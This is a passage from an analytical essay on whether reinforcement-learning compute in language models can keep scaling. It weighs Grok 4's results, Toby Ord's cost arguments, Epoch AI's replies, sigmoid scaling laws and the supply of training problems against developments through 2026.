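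A related argument is that hardware slowed the RL run. Most of the chips in Colossus were in servers too small to hold a very large model, which slows RL. Nvidia's newer GB200 systems link 72 chips closely enough to work as one large machine, but they made up only a small part of the cluster. The same run would have been faster on them, so the full effect of RL at this scale might not have shown before 2026.

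The hardware argument is persuasive only if the bars on xAI's chart represent GPU-time, in which case the model had less RL than the chart suggests. If the bars represent FLOP, they already account for slow hardware, and the gain is still modest for the amount of RL. The argument about xAI's inexperience applies either way, but it is difficult to test because any disappointing result could be blamed on the team. Both arguments weaken the case for diminishing returns, but neither shows that more RL would have worked better.

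### Why outsiders cannot isolate the effect of RL

xAI could answer the question with a simple experiment. It could take saved copies of Grok 4 from a tenth of the way through the RL run, a third of the way through and the end, and test them on the same unseen problems with the same tools. Any difference in their scores would then come from the additional training. xAI has published such a curve for Humanity's Last Exam, but it has not released the earlier copies, so nobody else can repeat the measurement or extend it to other tests.

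Grok 3's reasoning version is the closest available comparison, but it differs from Grok 4 in too many ways to isolate the effect of the extra compute. xAI also added verifiable problems from new fields, trained the model to use tools and claimed a sixfold gain in efficiency. More varied problems might have improved the model even with no increase in compute, and the extra compute might have achieved little without them, since a model learns nothing from problems it always solves. Wu said on the livestream that suitably hard problems were running short as the model improved. The effects of the compute and the new problems are therefore not simply additive, and even a perfect comparison of Grok 3 with Grok 4 could not separate them.

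Comparisons with rivals can also mislead because Grok 4 may beat them on questions that didn't require its extra RL. Epoch's reviewer asked how many trucks, each able to carry 2,000 pounds, are needed to move 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each in a single trip. Dividing the total weight by 2,000 gives three, but each truck can hold only 26 whole stones, so the answer is four. Through the API, Grok 4 was right in all ten attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro in three and o4-mini in none. But Grok 3's reasoning version already answered the question reliably with about a tenth of the RL.

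Some of the tests were also too easy to show a large improvement. Only four of the 105 problems in Epoch's composite had not been solved by any model. A model that goes from 85 to 88 per cent has gained a fifth of the points available, and even a much better model could have gained only 12 more. xAI itself wrote that Heavy "saturates most academic benchmarks". FrontierMath's hardest tier was too hard to show much improvement, and nearly every model scored close to zero on it.

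### Against Grok 3, against rivals and per dollar

Grok 4 improved substantially on xAI's earlier models. In the spring of 2025, *MathArena* reported that Grok 3 Mini, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 78 per cent on AIME and HMMT, compared with 85 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87 for o4-mini. Epoch's composite, which also includes the practice papers, put Grok 4 three points ahead of both. In a few months, xAI had thus gone from trailing those two models by 7 to 9 points to leading them narrowly. Part of that gain may come from model size, since Grok 3 Mini is smaller than Grok 3.

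Whether Grok 4's results against rivals justified the extra compute depends on whether xAI wanted to take a clear lead or to catch up. Grok 4 clearly led only on ARC-AGI-2, and Transformer reports that observers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. But xAI did catch up, which Epoch's reviewer called an impressive feat for such a young company and took as evidence that money is the main barrier to entry in AI mathematics. A latecomer with plenty of chips but fewer research ideas might reasonably accept small gains for the compute it used if that let it catch up quickly.

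The results are less favourable per dollar. Benchmark points have no dollar value to set against RL's share of an estimated $490 million training cost, but the prices users pay can be compared. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives Grok 4's cost on ARC-AGI-2 as $2 to $4 per task. At a success rate of 16 per cent, that is about $12 to $25 per solved puzzle. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, solved only 9.9 per cent but cost $0.73 per task, or about $7 per solved puzzle. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, Grok 4 scored 68 per cent and GPT-5 scored 65.7 per cent, but Grok 4 cost about twice as much.

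Grok 4 lost its lead on ARC-AGI-2 before the end of 2025. In its review of that year, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model it had verified. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent, more than twice Grok 4's score, at $2.20 per task, or less than $6 per solved task.

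## Can reinforcement-learning compute keep growing from here?

Reinforcement learning (RL) compute can keep growing, but not at the pace of late 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI increased it tenfold between two models released four months apart. A lab that uses 1 per cent as much compute for RL as for pretraining can raise RL compute tenfold with little increase in its total. Once it uses equal amounts for both, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total compute. It is far less certain how much each increase improves capability. The large gains of 2026 have not settled that question, because labs were also improving their pretraining, problem sets and algorithms.

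### The cost of the next tenfold increase

Toby Ord argued in detail in October 2025 that RL could not grow much further without a large increase in total training compute. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses 0.01. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10, or by 9 per cent. If RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, the same step raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much.

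| RL cost relative to pretraining | Total cost | Total with ten times more RL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 1.2 | 3 | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

If Grok 4's RL used only a fifth as many FLOP as its pretraining, increasing RL tenfold would multiply total FLOP by 2.5. But cost depends on GPU-time, so if the two stages used equal GPU-time, the total cost would still rise by Ord's factor of 5.5. That would raise Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4's training to about $2.7 billion.

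xAI's chart has no numbers, so Ord's starting point could be wrong. That would not change the argument much. A lab whose RL costs a tenth as much as its pretraining is only one tenfold step away from parity.

### What the extra compute buys

Ord estimates the benefit from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against RL compute, and the other plots it against test-time compute. Each horizontal axis is logarithmic and covers about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20 to 80 per cent with more test-time compute, but only from 33 to 66 per cent with more RL. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 percentage points for test-time compute and 16 for RL.

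Each tenfold increase in RL compute raises accuracy half as much as a tenfold increase in test-time compute, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more test-time compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

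To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses two outside estimates that 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more test-time compute. The o1 slopes imply that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce the same improvement. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, so Ord concludes that another jump of that size through RL alone is infeasible. For xAI, it would mean replacing every GPU in Colossus with five data centres the size of Colossus, and then using five years of the world's electricity. This comparison between RL and pretraining is the weakest step in the argument, because it multiplies uncertain conversion rates together and one of the two outside estimates comes from a study of board games.

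Ord's October essay allowed for one more jump in reasoning from ten times more RL. The next month's revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for "another jump or two" from ten or a hundred times more. Both versions call this the "end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, Ord thinks most gains would have to come from test-time compute.

Even if scaling RL well past parity with pretraining is expensive, it could still be profitable for a lab with enough users. Ord estimates that ten times as much RL improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. For Grok 4, the extra RL would have cost about $2.2 billion. Tripling the tokens would add twice the original cost of serving the model, so the extra RL would be cheaper if that original cost exceeded about $1.1 billion over the model's lifetime.

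### How reliable are the slopes?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies directly to Ord. It accepts that more test-time compute is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, but warns against relying on slopes read from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes. Ord's revised paper partly addresses this by including a version of the o1 graph with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range. However, both RL training curves still come from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

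Better algorithms could also make the slope steeper. Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method. If OpenAI could double o1's slope in the same way, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000 times more. The experiments were far smaller than o1's training, so this is only an illustration. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the training cost.

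Ord links the poor slope to how little a model learns from each attempt, with RL providing less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. A constant disadvantage would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without flattening it. Longer solutions might flatten it, because if their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times more compute is enough for only ten times as many steps. A developer could counter this by controlling the length of solutions.

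The cost of long answers is also falling. Epoch AI found that o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months. Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold per year, though benchmarks may overstate the capability of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

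A deeper disagreement is whether RL lets a model do things that no amount of extra thinking would have achieved. If it does, comparing RL with extra thinking by slope alone undervalues RL. Epoch believes it does, but agrees with Ord that the new abilities depend largely on longer outputs, which cost more to generate.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with small models trained on chess. RL made a model much more likely to solve a puzzle at the first attempt, but did much less for its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, which barely changed for the larger models. This suggests that RL often made models reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally. On hard puzzles, however, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had previously given a probability below 5 per cent. It also made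 some wrong moves more likely. The evidence therefore supports both sides, to a degree that depends on how hard the problem is for the model.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Ord's straight lines cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. Khatri and colleagues instead fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the share of problems a model solves during RL:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

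Here R(C) is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Take an invented model that starts at 20 per cent and has a ceiling of 80 per cent, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1:

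| RL compute in GPU-hours | Pass rate | Points gained in the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.5% | |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 24.5 |
| 100,000 | 74.5% | 24.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 79.4% | 4.9 |

The tenfold steps just before and just after the midpoint gain the same number of points, but the first takes 9,000 extra GPU-hours and the second takes 90,000. The next step takes 900,000 and gains only 5 points. A lab that measured only the middle of the curve would see a straight line and overestimate the gain from the last step.

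The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In its largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000, measured on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set. This is good evidence that a lab can forecast a stable run from its early stages, but much weaker evidence about Grok 4, whose RL would have needed more than a thousand times as many GPU-hours to match its pretraining compute.

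The formula holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of training data, and the ceiling can move. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent in one comparison. Allowing longer solutions slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL compute. A lab whose gains flatten may therefore do better to change the method or the model than to extend the run.

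### How much of the budget should go to RL?

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a limited compute budget by varying the number of attempts per problem, in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best number rose with the budget but leveled off at about 512, though they tested up to 2,048. The researchers argue that this is to be expected when the model and the problems stay the same. Making use of more compute then requires new problems.

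Shen and colleagues trained chess models of different sizes and stopped pretraining at different points before starting RL. With a small compute budget, it was best to spend nearly everything on pretraining, because RL achieved little with a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL increased, rising from 5 to 32 per cent of total FLOP for their model with 20 million parameters. Models pretrained for longer also improved faster during RL, as did a language model trained on mathematics.

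Equal FLOP for RL and pretraining would put RL at 50 per cent of the total, above any of these figures. If Grok 4's RL used a fifth to a third as many FLOP as pretraining, its share was 17 to 25 per cent, close to the best shares in the chess study. The match may be a coincidence, since Grok 4 used several hundred thousand times more compute than the largest budget the chess researchers modelled.

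The trend may not continue either. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which the best share of compute for RL does not rise steadily with the budget. That share is also larger when the worked examples used for training before RL contain more errors.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, doubt that any one law will cover all kinds of RL. They trained agents that were not language models to play two video games. Average game scores were hard to extrapolate, but ratings based on which agent did better in the same game were predictable for up to 100 times more compute. In one game, however, the best model size rose overall but fell over part of the range. A slope measured on one test, such as AIME, may therefore be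 a poor guide to other tasks.

### Running out of problems

Besides money, developers need hard problems, which Wu said on the livestream were in short supply. Musk's answer was that reality would have to become the test. The real world has an endless supply of hard problems, and cheating on tests there is difficult, but the results come slowly. A program can check eight answers to a sum almost instantly, while eight trials of a new drug would take years. Many chips would sit idle waiting for results unless developers could simulate them, and a simulation can be wrong.

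Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but someone has to build most RL tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a new industry of more than 35 companies that supply them. A copy of a website in which a model can practise often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. For programming, one automated system got 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 code changes in public projects, a yield of less than 5 per cent. Developers can create more by inserting bugs into working code, so the supply can grow, but each task takes work to build and check.

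Shortages of this kind help explain OpenAI's choices for GPT-5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because more post-training brought better returns than more pretraining. By Epoch's rough estimate, the new reasoning methods let a lab cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more problems to train on and more time. OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release a model soon, so it scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller one.

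GPT-5 shows that a lab can reach its practical limit on RL before it runs out of chips. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it learned to use post-training at that scale. Epoch also warned in September 2025 that post-training could not keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year.

### Forecasts and events

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. It would then grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow too. If xAI's chart is accurate, xAI's RL compute caught up only two months after the prediction.

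Spending since then is consistent with the predicted slowdown in compute growth. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, a tenfold increase in RL compute would take 20 to 25 months if RL's share of spending and prices stayed constant, compared with four months between o1 and o3. Cheaper chips or better use of them would shorten this. The estimates cover all uses of compute, including serving customers, so RL compute may have grown faster or slower. Epoch AI also expects growth at the top labs to depend more on world chip production once they hold a larger share of the supply.

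Some labs still had room to increase RL substantially while adding relatively little to total training compute. Ord thought in late 2025 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were probably not far from using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. But Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and that the share was still small for Gemini 3. If RL starts at 5 per cent of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only about 43 per cent.

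Progress did not slow as predicted. Grok 4 Heavy had scored 44.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools. Grok 4 scored 12 to 14 per cent on FrontierMath, and the writer Benjamin Todd reports that models had reached 94 per cent by September.

xAI did not keep the lead it had claimed in RL compute, at least not in results. According to the International Business Times, Musk admitted in November 2026 that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Musk expected Grok 5 to overtake it within two or three months. The admission says little about the returns to RL, because the two models differ in much more than the amount of RL they received.

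OpenAI's models provide the strongest evidence for crediting RL. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress must have come from later stages of training. But OpenAI also improved the problems and algorithms used in those stages, and the finished models used more test-time compute. Kourabi and Patel attribute the gains to post-training and RL compute without separating these effects.

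Other labs' results also suggest that pretraining contributed to recent gains. Kourabi and Patel credit it with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its small share of post-training, came within 4 points of Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Kourabi and Patel also wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining, so even its later gains may not come from RL alone. RL clearly contributed to the progress of 2026, but the public evidence does not show how much of that progress came from additional RL compute. Ord's cost calculations still hold, but the suggestion that labs might be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence looks much too pessimistic.
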